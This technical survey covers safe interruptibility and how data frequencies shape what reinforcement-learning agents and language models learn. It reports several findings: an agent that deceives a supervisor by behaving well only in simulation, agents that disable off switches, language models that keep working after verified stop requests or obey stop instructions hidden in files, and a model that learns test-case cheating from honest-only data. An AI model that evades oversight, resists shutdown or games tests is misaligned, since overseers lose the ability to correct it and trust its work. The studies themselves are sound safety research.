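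Virtual Sarsa extends Safe Sarsa to these more general modifications. Both algorithms are on-policy, so whether an agent learns on-policy or off-policy doesn't predict whether it ignores interruptions.

The convergence results for the three table-based methods assume infinitely many updates to every state-action pair, which random exploration alone doesn't guarantee if the overseer keeps overriding it. Empirical Sarsa may also have nothing to converge to. Langlois and Everitt give an example with a discount factor of 0.9 and three actions. The first gives 2 and ends the episode, the second gives −2 and ends it, and the third gives 1 and lets the agent choose again. The overseer replaces the third action with the second only if the agent's policy picks the third with certainty. As long as the agent sometimes picks the first action instead, the third is worth at least 2.8 and has the highest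 value. Once the agent always picks the third, the overseer overrides it and its value drops to $1 - 0.9\times 2 = -0.8$, which is less than the 2 from the first action, so no greedy policy is consistent with its own values.

To compare the algorithms, Langlois and Everitt built an environment in which the agent chooses between working in a simulation and working in reality. Doing the job honestly gives a reward of 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward gives 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent reaches reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor makes the agent abort, which gives a reward of −3. In 10% of episodes, the environment sends the agent to the option it didn't choose. The average rewards below follow from these numbers.

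| Algorithm | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | tries to exploit, must abort | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit, must abort | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | reality | works honestly | exploits | 2.7 |

Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. An agent that worked honestly throughout would have earned a reward of 1.8. Evolution strategies earned more by deceiving the supervisor with good behavior only in the simulation. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious.

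Ignoring modifications isn't always desirable. In two small test worlds based on designs by Jan Leike and colleagues, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left an off switch alone but drank whisky that made 90% of their later moves random. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. A designer can get the right behaviour in both cases by crediting the executed action when a human interrupts and the intended action when the whisky changes the agent's move. The agent then treats the whisky's effect, but not the interruption, as part of its environment. This works only if the modification depends on what the policy would do in the current state, not on what it would do in other states.

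In the off-switch test, own-count steps of $1/k$ made the agents extremely slow to learn the downside of permanent interruption, so Langlois and Everitt used a constant step size of 0.1 instead.

### Several agents learning together

An agent can also learn from interruptions to someone else. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. But Adam is afraid to brake when Bob's car is close behind, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely. Adam then can't slow down safely if the road is icy. Giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm designed for a single agent doesn't prevent this.

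Several learning agents may never settle on an optimal policy, so the definition for one agent doesn't apply to them. El Mhamdi and colleagues instead require that every combination of state and actions keep occurring and that interruptions not change the distribution of any single update, given the current estimates, the state and the action. Interruptions can still make some updates more frequent than others, which may affect which equilibrium the agents reach if there are several.

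Q-learning meets the requirement if each agent sees everyone's actions and stores a value for every combination of them, but not if each agent records only its own actions. Suppose agents A and B each choose 0 or 1 and both receive 1 if their choices match. B prefers 1 and explores 10% of the time, so it chooses 0 in 5% of steps, and A's average reward for choosing 0 is 0.05. If a human makes B choose 1 in 90% of steps, that average falls to 0.005, so the interruptions change what A learns even though A has no record of them.

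El Mhamdi and colleagues fix this by telling every agent when a human has interrupted any of them and discarding those steps. In the example, the remaining steps again give A an average of 0.05. Discarding is harmless here because the decision to interrupt depends only on the state and on chance, so the remaining steps have the same mix of choices and outcomes as steps without interruptions. If the human instead interrupted B only when it was about to choose 0, discarding those steps would leave A with an average of 0. Discarding steps because of the state they led to causes the same bias as deleting interrupted episodes.

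More agents also need slower schedules. In the worst case, humans press every agent's button at every step, and a rare combination of actions occurs only when all the agents explore and ignore their buttons at once. With two agents on the square-root schedule, this probability falls like $1/n^2$, so such combinations eventually stop occurring. To keep them occurring, each agent's probabilities of exploring and of ignoring its button could fall no faster than $n^{-1/4}$, so each agent would still ignore about 3% of presses after a million visits.

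### Policy search

Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether methods that adjust a policy directly, without estimating action values, could easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt conclude that evolution strategies, one such method, learn to evade the overseer because they keep whatever earns more reward.

REINFORCE, a classic policy-gradient method, makes each executed action more likely in proportion to the return that follows. Suppose a car with one state earns 1 for driving fast and 0.8 for driving slowly, and a human makes it drive slowly with probability $\theta$. If its own policy chooses fast with probability $p$, the expected update to the log-odds of driving fast is proportional to

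$$p\,\bigl[(1-\theta)(1-0.2p) - 0.8\bigr].$$

Without interruptions this is positive whenever $p$ is between 0 and 1, so the car learns to drive fast. When the human interrupts 10% of steps, $p$ settles at about 56%, and at 20% or more the car learns to always drive slowly. It copies the human because every slow step, including the forced ones, earns a positive reward. If the designer subtracts 1 from both rewards, the car learns to drive fast at any interruption rate. As with skew in average-reward learning, the result depends on where the designer puts zero on the reward scale.

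Discarding the interrupted steps solves the problem in this example, because only the car's own choices remain. But with several states, later interruptions still lower the return after an earlier action, so the agent can learn to avoid interruption, as Sarsa does.

Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE on a harder case, in which three actions have rewards of 1, 0 and −1 and the overseer favours whichever is least likely under the agent's policy. Q-learning always chose the first action and earned −0.46 on average, while evolution strategies learned to exploit the overseer's rule and earned 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices between the first two actions and earned −0.54, less than the agents that ignored the overseer. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of REINFORCE's behaviour to future work.

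Engineers often want the agent to take the override into account. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) studies safeguards that replace each unsafe action with the nearest safe one. The designer can treat the safeguard as part of the environment or build it into the policy, and under mild assumptions the optimal values are the same. But in both versions, many unsafe actions lead to the same safe action and the same reward, so the agent gets little information about how to stop proposing unsafe ones. Designers commonly add a penalty for each correction. This may be sensible if the safeguard will always be present, but it gives the agent a reason to avoid corrections, which is the opposite of what safe interruptibility aims for.

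### Dangerous states and memory

The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa require the agent to keep trying every action, including those the human wants to stop. In the example above, each of the seven rare updates happens because the agent ignores the stop button and takes an action it doesn't prefer. At the edge of a cliff, the agent may not be able to recover from one such action. The proofs exclude this case by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other.

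An overseer could instead make the agent obey every time in such states. But the agent would then never update its value estimates for the forbidden actions, and if those estimates started high, they could keep leading it to the cliff. A realistic simulator could supply the missing updates without real falls.

Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker form of safe interruptibility for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They present it as a counterexample to the concern that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown reduces its expected reward. But no computer could run this agent, so the proof shows only that high ability and safe interruptibility are compatible in principle.

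Practical agents usually use a neural network instead of a table, so an update to one state-action pair also changes the estimates for others. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that such a network may overfit to the states that interruptions push the agent into.

An agent with memory can also have trouble after the human hands back control. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) simulates drones that use their memory of earlier observations to avoid other aircraft. During an override, a drone's memory keeps changing in response to manoeuvres that its own policy didn't choose. In the simulations, this made the memory less informative and raised the risk of collision afterwards. The best redesign, which gives the network information about the interruption, reduced collisions after interruptions by 74%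 without worsening uninterrupted flights. Safe interruptibility concerns what an agent learns from interruptions during training, so it doesn't protect against this problem.

### Language-model agents

Recent studies of agents built on language models mostly measure how a trained model responds to an interruption. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) calls web agents "interruptible" if they can adapt when a user changes the instructions halfway through a task. In *ShutdownMod* (2026), which is closer to Orseau and Armstrong's concern, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues inserted stop requests into recorded work sessions and ran 63,000 tests on seven models. The models could check a digital signature before deciding whether to stop.

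The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% in sessions recorded from real developers. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks. Some models carried on after confirming the signature, often saying they wanted to finish their work. The researchers didn't vary the training, so these results don't show whether interruptions during training would make resistance more or less likely. The setting also differs from Orseau and Armstrong's, where the interruption policy takes over and the agent can't choose whether to comply.

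One line of work changes the reward to train agents not to resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes experiments in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues rewarded agents in small grid worlds for being neutral about how long they run. The agents learned to choose almost evenly between shorter and longer runs while doing their tasks nearly as well as possible.

A text request, unlike the idealised stop button, may come from someone with no authority to stop the agent. When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check, Qwen's non-compliance rate on the command-line tasks rose to 47.5%. They also hid 32 stop requests per model in files and query results that the agents read. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually complied with genuine requests, stopped for 26 of the hidden ones, while Qwen stopped for none.

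## Shared parameters: when data frequency sets the compromise

When an agent faces more situations than it could ever visit, a table is impractical, so the agent usually computes its estimates from a smaller set of parameters that many situations share. How often each situation appears in the data the overseer provides can then determine the agent's final estimates, even in discounted problems where a table would reach the correct values.

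Take an agent with a single parameter $\theta$, which serves as its estimate in two situations. The correct value is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. If a share $p$ of the updates comes from the second situation, the average gap between target and estimate is

$$(1-p)(0-\theta) + p\,(1-\theta) = p - \theta .$$

The estimate therefore settles at $p$. If 30% of the updates come from the second situation, it settles at 0.3, which is wrong in both situations. When the agent can also choose a safe alternative worth 0.6, it takes the alternative in both situations if $p$ is below 0.6 and in neither if $p$ is above 0.6. The right policy is to take it only in the first situation.

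With many situations, let $g_i(\theta)$ be the average change that an update from situation $i$ makes to the parameters, apart from the step size, and let $w_i$ be the situation's share of the updates. A fixed point then only has to satisfy

$$\sum_i w_i\, g_i(\theta) = 0 .$$

In a table, each $g_i$ changes a different entry, so every $g_i$ must be zero and positive weights make no difference. When situations share parameters, the terms can cancel, and the weights determine where they do.

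Own-count steps of $1/k$ give both situations equal weight, so $\theta$ settles at 0.5 whatever the overseer does. That value is still a compromise, and it is wrong in both situations.

### Grouping states

The mildest form of sharing divides the states into groups and stores one value per group. In *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming* (1996), Tsitsiklis and Van Roy show that such a learner converges under any sampling of the states, as long as every group keeps receiving updates with suitable step sizes. Sampling some groups more often than others doesn't affect the limit, for the same reason as in a table, but sampling some states within a group more often does. The group's value settles at the average of its members' targets, weighted by how often the overseer samples each state.

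If the optimal values within each group differ by at most $e$, the final estimates are off by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$. With $e = 1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, the error can be as large as 10. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy give an example that reaches the bound. They expect that sampling many representative members of a group will usually give a much smaller error, but note that nobody yet understood how the sampling affects it. If all members of a group have the same optimal value, the sampling doesn't affect the final estimates.

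### Linear temporal-difference learning

More flexible agents describe each state $s$ by a list of numbers $\phi(s)$, called features, and estimate its value as the weighted sum $\theta^\top\phi(s)$. Temporal-difference learning for a fixed policy then changes all the parameters at once:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\bigl[R + \gamma\,\theta^\top\phi(s') - \theta^\top\phi(s)\bigr]\,\phi(s).$$

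Let $\Phi$ be the matrix with the features of each state as its rows, $P$ the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, $r$ the average rewards, and $W$ the diagonal matrix of update frequencies. Setting the expected update to zero gives the fixed point

$$\theta_W = \bigl(\Phi^\top W (I-\gamma P)\,\Phi\bigr)^{-1}\,\Phi^\top W r ,$$

provided the inverse exists. With one feature per state, as in a table, $W$ cancels. With fewer features than states, it generally doesn't.

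Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, explain the fixed point as the set of estimates that two operations, applied in turn, leave unchanged. The first replaces each estimate with its target, and the second finds the parameters that best fit these targets, weighting each state's squared error by how often that state is updated.

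If each state's share of the updates equals the share of time the agent spends there when following the policy, the combined operation is a contraction and the estimates converge. Their error, weighted by these shares, is at most $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$ times the smallest error possible with those features, or about 2.3 times at a discount factor of 0.9. Under other frequencies, the fitting step can enlarge errors by more than discounting shrinks them.

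### A third of the updates is too much

The simplest example has two states and no rewards, so both states have value 0. The first state leads to the second, and the second leads to itself. Their features are 1 and 2, so the estimates are $\theta$ and $2\theta$, and $\theta = 0$ makes both exactly right. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy introduced this example in 1996 for a method that repeatedly refits all the estimates. *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* (Sutton, Mahmood and White, 2015) adapted it to temporal-difference learning with a discount factor of 0.9.

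An update in the first state has the target $0.9 \times 2\theta = 1.8\theta$, which is $0.8\theta$ above the estimate, so it moves $\theta$ away from zero. An update in the second state has the same target, but the estimate there is $2\theta$, so the gap is $-0.2\theta$. The feature doubles its effect on the parameter, to $-0.4\theta$. If the first state receives a share $p$ of the updates, the expected update is proportional to

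$$0.8\,p\,\theta - 0.4\,(1-p)\,\theta = (1.2\,p - 0.4)\,\theta .$$

The parameter therefore goes to zero if $p$ is below one third and diverges if $p$ is above it. With equal shares and a step size of 0.01, it doubles about every 350 updates. A smaller step size only slows the growth. At a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold falls from one third to about 4%.

Sutton and colleagues explain why an agent that learns from its own path avoids this. After the agent enters a state with a high estimate, it must either stay or leave, and the updates from such states eventually lower the estimate unless real rewards justify it. An overseer who supplies mostly updates from the first state removes those corrections, even if the data come from the agent's own policy. In a similar example, *Selective Credit Assignment* (2022) finds divergence at any discount factor above 0.5 if the agent learns only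 from the transitions out of the first state.

Own-count steps protect an average-reward agent with a table, but they can cause this failure in an agent with shared parameters. With a shared step size, it is safe for the overseer to give the first state 20% of the updates. Own-count steps of $1/k$ raise that state's effective share to 50%, and $\theta$ diverges.

No fixed set of frequencies is safe for every problem. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy prove in their 1997 paper that if the discount factor is close enough to 1, then for any way of sampling states that ignores the environment's dynamics, the estimates diverge for some environment and set of features. *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains* (2025) shows that learning converges, under a condition on the discount factor, if the chains under the evaluated policy and the data-collecting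 policy are both reversible and allow the same transitions. A chain is reversible if, in the long run, the agent moves from any state to another as often as it moves back. The two-state example isn't reversible, because the agent never returns to the first state.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that ordinary data selection can create the problem. It discusses a method for inferring rewards from behaviour that keeps only transitions in which an expert took a chosen "anchor" action. Selecting by state-action pair in this way would be harmless for a discounted table. But the remaining states do not appear at the frequencies they would if an agent always took the anchor action, so the convergence guarantee no longer holds.

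### Bad fixed points before divergence

Adding a reward shows what happens on the safe side of the threshold. Suppose the second state gives a reward of 1 at every step, so the first state is worth 9 and the second 10. No single parameter can represent both, but $\theta = 5$ gives estimates of 5 and 10. The fixed point is now

$$\theta = \frac{2\,(1-p)}{0.4 - 1.2\,p} .$$

| First state's share of updates | Estimate, first state (worth 9) | Estimate, second state (worth 10) | Second estimate with the best-fitting parameter |
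|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 6.4 | 12.9 | 10.2 |
| 20% | 10 | 20 | 10.5 |
| 30% | 35 | 70 | 10.8 |
| 50% | diverges | diverges | 11.6 |

The last column gives the parameter that minimises the squared distance to the true values under the same weights, and this parameter hardly changes. Learning from complete returns would settle there too, since those targets don't contain $\theta$. The large errors come from targets that contain the agent's own estimates. At a share of 30%, learning is stable but the agent's estimate is seven times too high. If the agent could choose between entering the second state and an alternative worth 15, it would choose correctly at a share of 10% but not at 20%.

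If some parameter setting represents the true values exactly, it is a fixed point under every weighting. *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy RL* (2025) proves this and gives a necessary and sufficient condition, called rank invariance, for every fixed point to represent the true values. The condition always holds when the data come from the policy itself. In the example without rewards, it fails only when the first state's share is exactly one third, because the expected update is then zero for every $\theta$. Above one third, zero is again the only fixed point, but the estimates move away from it.

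Some errors in the policy persist under every weighting. *Reinforcement Learning From State and Temporal Differences* (2025) describes a problem with two states, A and B, in which the agent needs a negative parameter to rank B above A, as it should. Temporal-difference learning produces a different parameter, which fits the state values better. Suppose, for example, that A has feature 2 and is worth 10, while B has feature 1 and is worth 11. If the agent learns from complete returns, every positive weighting gives a positive parameter, so the agent always ranks A first. An overseer would have to change the features or the learning rule to correct the ranking.

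### State weights in policy gradients

In policy-gradient methods, $\theta$ holds the parameters of the policy. If $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ and $q_\pi(s,a)$ is that action's value under the current policy, many of these methods have an expected update proportional to

$$\sum_s w(s) \sum_a \frac{\partial \pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\partial\theta}\, q_\pi(s,a) .$$

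With a full table, each state has its own parameters, so the expected update, a weighted sum over states, is zero only if every state's term is zero. The stationary points, where this holds, are therefore the same for all positive state weights. When states share parameters, the stationary points can depend on the weights, even if the agent knows every $q_\pi(s,a)$ exactly.

*An Off-policy Policy Gradient Theorem Using Emphatic Weightings* (Imani, Graves and White, 2018) demonstrates this with three states. From the start state, action A0 leads to S1 and action A1 leads to S2. The agent cannot tell S1 and S2 apart, so it must use the same action probabilities in both. A0 is the better action in S1, and A1 is the better action in S2. Suppose the better action gives a reward of 2 in S1 and 1 in S2, the ratio in the paper's version with continuous actions, and the other action gives no reward.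 The best policy takes A0 everywhere, for a total reward of 2 from the start state.

The behaviour that generates the data takes A1 75% of the time, so S1 receives 12.5% of the updates and S2 receives 37.5%. The push towards A0 is proportional to $0.125 \times 2 = 0.25$ and the push towards A1 to $0.375 \times 1 = 0.375$, so the agent moves towards A1 in both S1 and S2. This makes S1 less valuable, so the agent also learns to prefer A1 in the start state and ends up earning 1. In their experiment, Imani and colleagues started the agent close to the optimum, with a 90% probability of A0 in every state, and this weighting still moved it away from the optimum.

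The update is wrong because it ignores how the policy affects which states the agent reaches. Imani and colleagues prove that the correct weight for each state is the expected number of visits to it when the agent starts in a state drawn from the data and then follows its own policy. With a 90% probability of A0, the weight of S1 is $0.125 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.575$ and that of S2 is $0.375 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.425$. The push is now 1.15 towards A0 and 0.425 towards A1, so the agent finds the best policy. A simpler remedy in this example is to give S1 more than half as many updates as S2, which also makes A0 win, but the overseer has to know the rewards to choose that ratio.

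Programmers can also skew the state weights by accident. For a discounted goal, the correct update multiplies the contribution of step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota and Thomas (2019) examined eight algorithms in a popular software library and found that all eight leave out this factor. Only one of the accompanying papers acknowledged the omission.

To show the possible harm, Nota and Thomas construct a problem in which one parameter sets the probability $p$ of action $a_1$ in every state. At the first decision, $a_1$ pays 1 and $a_2$ pays −1. At the second, $a_1$ pays −2 and later brings 100, while $a_2$ pays 2 and later brings −100. The discount factor is 0, so only the first reward should count and the second decision should have no weight. Without the factor $\gamma^t$, both decisions have a weight of 1, and the expected update is

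$$2p(1-p) - 4p(1-p) = -2p(1-p).$$

The agent learns to always take $a_2$. This gives the worst possible first reward (−1) and the worst possible total (−99), whereas $a_1$ would have given 1 and 99. With separate parameters for each state, the agent would learn to take $a_1$ at the first decision.

Nota and Thomas also prove that the update without the factor need not be the gradient of any function. In their example, two states have separate parameters, and the update still pushes both parameters towards the best policy when the discount factor is positive. So an update that isn't a gradient isn't harmful in itself. They note that methods without the factor work well in practice and that nobody knows exactly why.

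Even when a table stores a separate entry for each state, the weights must not vanish too quickly. An agent that learns only in states its current policy visits may stop improving in the others. *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde* (Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2021) allows updates to use any distribution of states and gives a necessary and sufficient condition on these distributions for convergence to an optimal policy. Its agent has one policy that exploits what it knows and another that only explores, and learns from a mixture of their data. In tests on finite problems, the agent recovered better from bad policies without learning more slowly.

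### Models that can fit all their data

The compromise disappears if one setting of the parameters is right in every situation. Suppose the agent with targets 0 and 1 gets a second parameter, $b$, and estimates $a$ in the first situation and $a+b$ in the second. Then $a = 0$ and $b = 1$ fit both targets. Every $g_i$ is zero at that setting, so the weighted sum is zero for any weights.

The weights still affect the path. The table gives the two estimates along the average path, starting from $a = b = 0$ with a step size of 0.01. In the last row, each update also shrinks both parameters by 0.1%, a simple form of regularisation.

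| | Second situation gets 90% of updates | Second situation gets 10% of updates |
|---|---|---|
| After 1,000 updates | 0.31 and 0.98 | 0.04 and 0.64 |
| After 10,000 updates | 0.00 and 1.00 | 0.00 and 1.00 |
| With regularisation, in the limit | 0.31 and 0.93 | 0.05 and 0.52 |

An agent choosing between these situations and an alternative worth 0.6 would have the right policy in every case except the one with regularisation and a 10% share, where it would undervalue the second situation.

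This simple model has only one perfect fit. Large neural networks usually have many, and the error weights might in principle determine which one the network reaches. Byrd and Lipton tested this in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018). They trained image classifiers and other networks, weighting errors on one class up to 256 times as heavily as errors on the other. The weights had a large effect early in training, but after enough passes through the data, the results for most weights were indistinguishable from unweighted training. Penalising large parameters (L2 regularisation) restored some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), found the same fading effect on the CIFAR-10 image collection.

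Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, give a theoretical account of the fading. The main idea is easiest to see with a classifier's margin $m$, which measures how confidently it gives the correct answer. For large margins, the usual loss is about $e^{-m}$, and a weight $v$ on an example changes it to

$$v\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\ln v)} .$$

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as lowering the example's margin by $\ln 256 \approx 5.5$. Once the classifier separates the training data, further training raises all the margins without limit, so a fixed difference of 5.5 matters less and less. In linear models, the boundary between the classes approaches the one with the largest margin, whatever the example weights.

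The effect of the weights depends on the loss. If the loss fell like $1/m$ in the margin $m$, rather than exponentially, a weight of 256 would be equivalent to dividing the margin by 256, which matters however large the margins become. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) points out that the experiments in which weights had no effect all used losses with exponential tails. A designer can therefore keep the weights effective by choosing a different loss.

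Real training runs may also end long before they reach the limit. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) notes that even linear models approach the largest-margin boundary exponentially slowly, so the loss weights can remain useful throughout any practical training run. The loss weights also matter when the model is too small to fit all the training data. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies such a case, in which engineers keep most of a trained network fixed and retrain only its last layer.

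Longer training can sometimes replace weighting the examples. *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (2026) considers training sets in which some examples represent a larger part of the population than others. If one of 1,000 examples represents 5% of all cases, it has a weight of only 0.1% in ordinary training, and part of the bound on the network's error is 50 times larger than with balanced data. Weighting the example by the share it represents removes this factor of 50. Training until the ordinary loss is 50 times smaller can also compensate.

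All of this applies to networks that minimise an error on fixed targets. For them, a perfect fit has the lowest possible loss under any positive weights, so small steps don't drive the network away from it. This isn't guaranteed in temporal-difference learning, because the targets change with the parameters. In the two-state example without rewards, $\theta = 0$ fits all the data, but learning still diverges. A perfect fit may also be impossible when outcomes are random, as with the cart's deliveries, which yield either 12 or 0 for the same action.

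### Correcting the frequencies

When prioritised replay is used with a table, its importance weights only have to correct for which of a state-action pair's outcomes are replayed, but when pairs share parameters, the weights also have to correct for how often each pair is replayed.

Suppose the agent with one parameter has stored equal numbers of targets 0 and 1 but replays the 1s 90% of the time. With weights raised to the power $\beta$, the ratio between the two effective rates is $9^{1-\beta}$. The estimate settles at 0.9 without correction, 0.79 when $\beta = 0.4$ and 0.5 when $\beta = 1$. The full correction restores the mixture in the agent's memory, but someone's choices about what to collect determined that mixture.

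Prioritised replay can also make a stable learner diverge. In the two-state example without rewards, the gap between target and estimate is four times as large in the first state as in the second. Suppose 20% of the stored transitions start in the first state, a share at which learning is stable. If the agent replays transitions in proportion to the gap raised to the power 0.6, that share rises to about 36%, and the parameter diverges. Correction weights with $\beta = 0.4$ lower the effective share to 29%, which makes learning stable again.

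Emphatic weightings aim for a mixture that guarantees stability. The method of Sutton and colleagues keeps a running quantity

$$F_t = 1 + \gamma\,\rho_{t-1}\,F_{t-1}, \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy that the agent evaluates and $\mu$ the one that produces the data. It multiplies each update by $F_t\rho_t$. A state then counts not only when the data start there but also when the evaluated policy would lead there from earlier states. Sutton and colleagues prove that the expected update is stable for any data-collecting policy that sometimes takes every action the evaluated policy takes.

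In their version of the two-state example, the agent can move to either state. The data-collecting policy chooses each with equal probability, while the evaluated policy always moves to the second. The emphatic weights are 0.5 for the first state and $0.5 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots = 9.5$ for the second, so the first state's effective share falls from 50% to 5%. If the overseer changes the first state's initial share to $p$, its effective share becomes $p/10$, which cannot reach one third.

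Another group of methods, gradient-TD, uses a second set of parameters to make learning stable and keeps the original state weights, but it can still converge to poor estimates. With equal shares and a reward of 1 in the second state, the ordinary update has a fixed point at $\theta = -5$. Ordinary learning moves away from this point, but a gradient-TD method would converge to it and value the two states at −5 and −10, although no reward is negative. The emphatic weights lead to estimates of about 5.6 and 11.2, much closer to the true values of 9 and 10.

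Emphatic weighting adds noise. In the example, $\rho$ is 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, so $F_t$ is usually small but occasionally enormous. Its average stays finite, but its variance grows without limit because $\gamma^2$ times the average of $\rho^2$ is $0.81 \times 2 = 1.62$, which exceeds 1. *On Convergence of Emphatic Temporal-Difference Learning* (2015) shows that the method still converges. In *A First Empirical Study of Emphatic Temporal Difference Learning*, Ghiassian, Rafiee and Sutton (2017) compared it with ordinary temporal-difference learning on Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The emphatic method ended with a lower error, but it learned much more slowly when the data came from a different policy.

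## Language models: what changing the data mix has done

A large language model is a neural network, usually with billions of parameters, that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Developers first train it to predict a huge collection of text (pretraining), then continue on a smaller, more carefully chosen collection (midtraining). They then turn it into an assistant (post-training) by fine-tuning it on example conversations and often by using reinforcement learning. Developers act as overseers whenever they choose the mix of data.

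No convergence theorem covers language models, which use the same parameters for all kinds of text and stop training long before any limit. The results for simpler learners only suggest that the frequency of data should matter most where examples conflict and the model can't fit them all, and least where it can.

### Removing examples of a habit

In 2026, Rosser and Lee tested whether developers can remove a habit from a model by deleting the training examples that seem to teach it. They added a small set of weights to the midtrained version of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and fine-tuned those weights on about 25,000 examples. They then chose seven habits of the resulting model, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of a question, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

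For each habit, the researchers ranked the training examples by how much each seemed to contribute to it. They based some rankings on another language model's judgments, and others on the network's internal activity or on estimates of each example's effect on the parameters. They then deleted the top 10% or 25%, retrained the model, and compared the result with that of deleting the same number of examples at random.

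This skew removes all or nearly all of one kind of data. It weakened refusal, as one would expect, but for the other habits targeted deletion mostly did no better than random deletion. Deleting 10% of the data didn't make the model tell users any less often that their feelings are valid, even though only about 0.2% of the examples contain "valid" together with a word such as "feeling" or "concern". Rosser and Lee also removed every bold marker from the training data, and the model used bold type as often as before.

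The ranking methods can work, as a test with a known culprit showed. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless chats. Fine-tuning on such narrow bad advice can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. They then deleted half of the mixture in different ways:

| Method of deletion | Risky examples left | Harmless examples left | Misaligned answers |
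|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6,000 | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| random | 2,981 | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| estimated effect on parameters | 1,751 | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| change in internal activity | 1,942 | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| classifier on internal activity | 1,417 | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| model judge | 163 | 5,837 | 0.00% |

The frequency of risky examples clearly affects the model here, but so do other factors. Random deletion barely changes the proportions and still lowers the rate of misaligned answers, which suggests that the number of risky examples matters as well as their share. Which examples remain also matters, since the method based on changes in internal activity leaves more risky examples than the one based on parameter effects, yet halves that rate.

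Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for why the habits persist. One is that nearly every example teaches the habit a little. Suppose the 0.2% of examples that validate feelings each push the model towards doing so ten times as hard as any other example. Deleting all of them would remove only about 2% of the total push. The other is that the model already has the habit after midtraining, as part of an assistant character that almost any fine-tuning brings out.

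Rosser and Lee find some evidence for the second explanation. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone produced most of the habits, though bold type and validating feelings were weaker and refusal didn't increase. Refusal returned when they added the examples their methods had ranked highest for it. The midtraining data also included a collection from which OLMo's developers had drawn part of the fine-tuning data. When they started from a version without midtraining, filtering worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings.

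It remains unclear why filtering the midtrained model's data didn't remove the habit of validating feelings, since a separate test suggested that the model had learned it in fine-tuning. In that test, Rosser and Lee cut off answers just before a habit appeared and had the midtrained and fine-tuned models continue them. The filtering experiment was also small, using 1% of the original fine-tuning data, and only 49% of the resulting model's answers passed as usable assistant answers, compared with 98% for the published model.

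### Honest answers that taught cheating

Deleting data by outcome can even strengthen the behaviour that the overseer wants to remove. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one test case was wrong. The model could pass every test only by cheating, with code that treated the faulty case specially. They told it to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and it cheated in 28% of its answers. They then used a model judge and manual checks to keep only honest solutions, and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the 146 that remained.

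The model cheated less after training on prompts that kept the instruction, as one would expect. After training on prompts without it, the model cheated more on new problems of the same kind, even though every solution in its training data was honest.

The filter checked only the final code, but the model also learned to imitate the reasoning before it. Half of the kept answers mentioned the test cases in their reasoning, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. A made-up example shows how this could raise cheating. Suppose the model cheats in 40% of answers whose reasoning mentions the tests and in 10% of the others. With the instruction, it mentions the tests in 60% of answers, so it cheats in 28% of all answers, and half of its honest answers mention the tests. Without the instruction, it mentions them in only 10% of answers and cheats in 13%. If training on the kept answers first teaches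 it to mention the tests in half of its answers, its cheating without the instruction rises to 25%. In this example, enough further training would remove the cheating, because none of the kept answers contains any.

Russo's guarantee for imitating successes doesn't apply here, because the answers came from a model given a different instruction, not from the imitator's starting policy.

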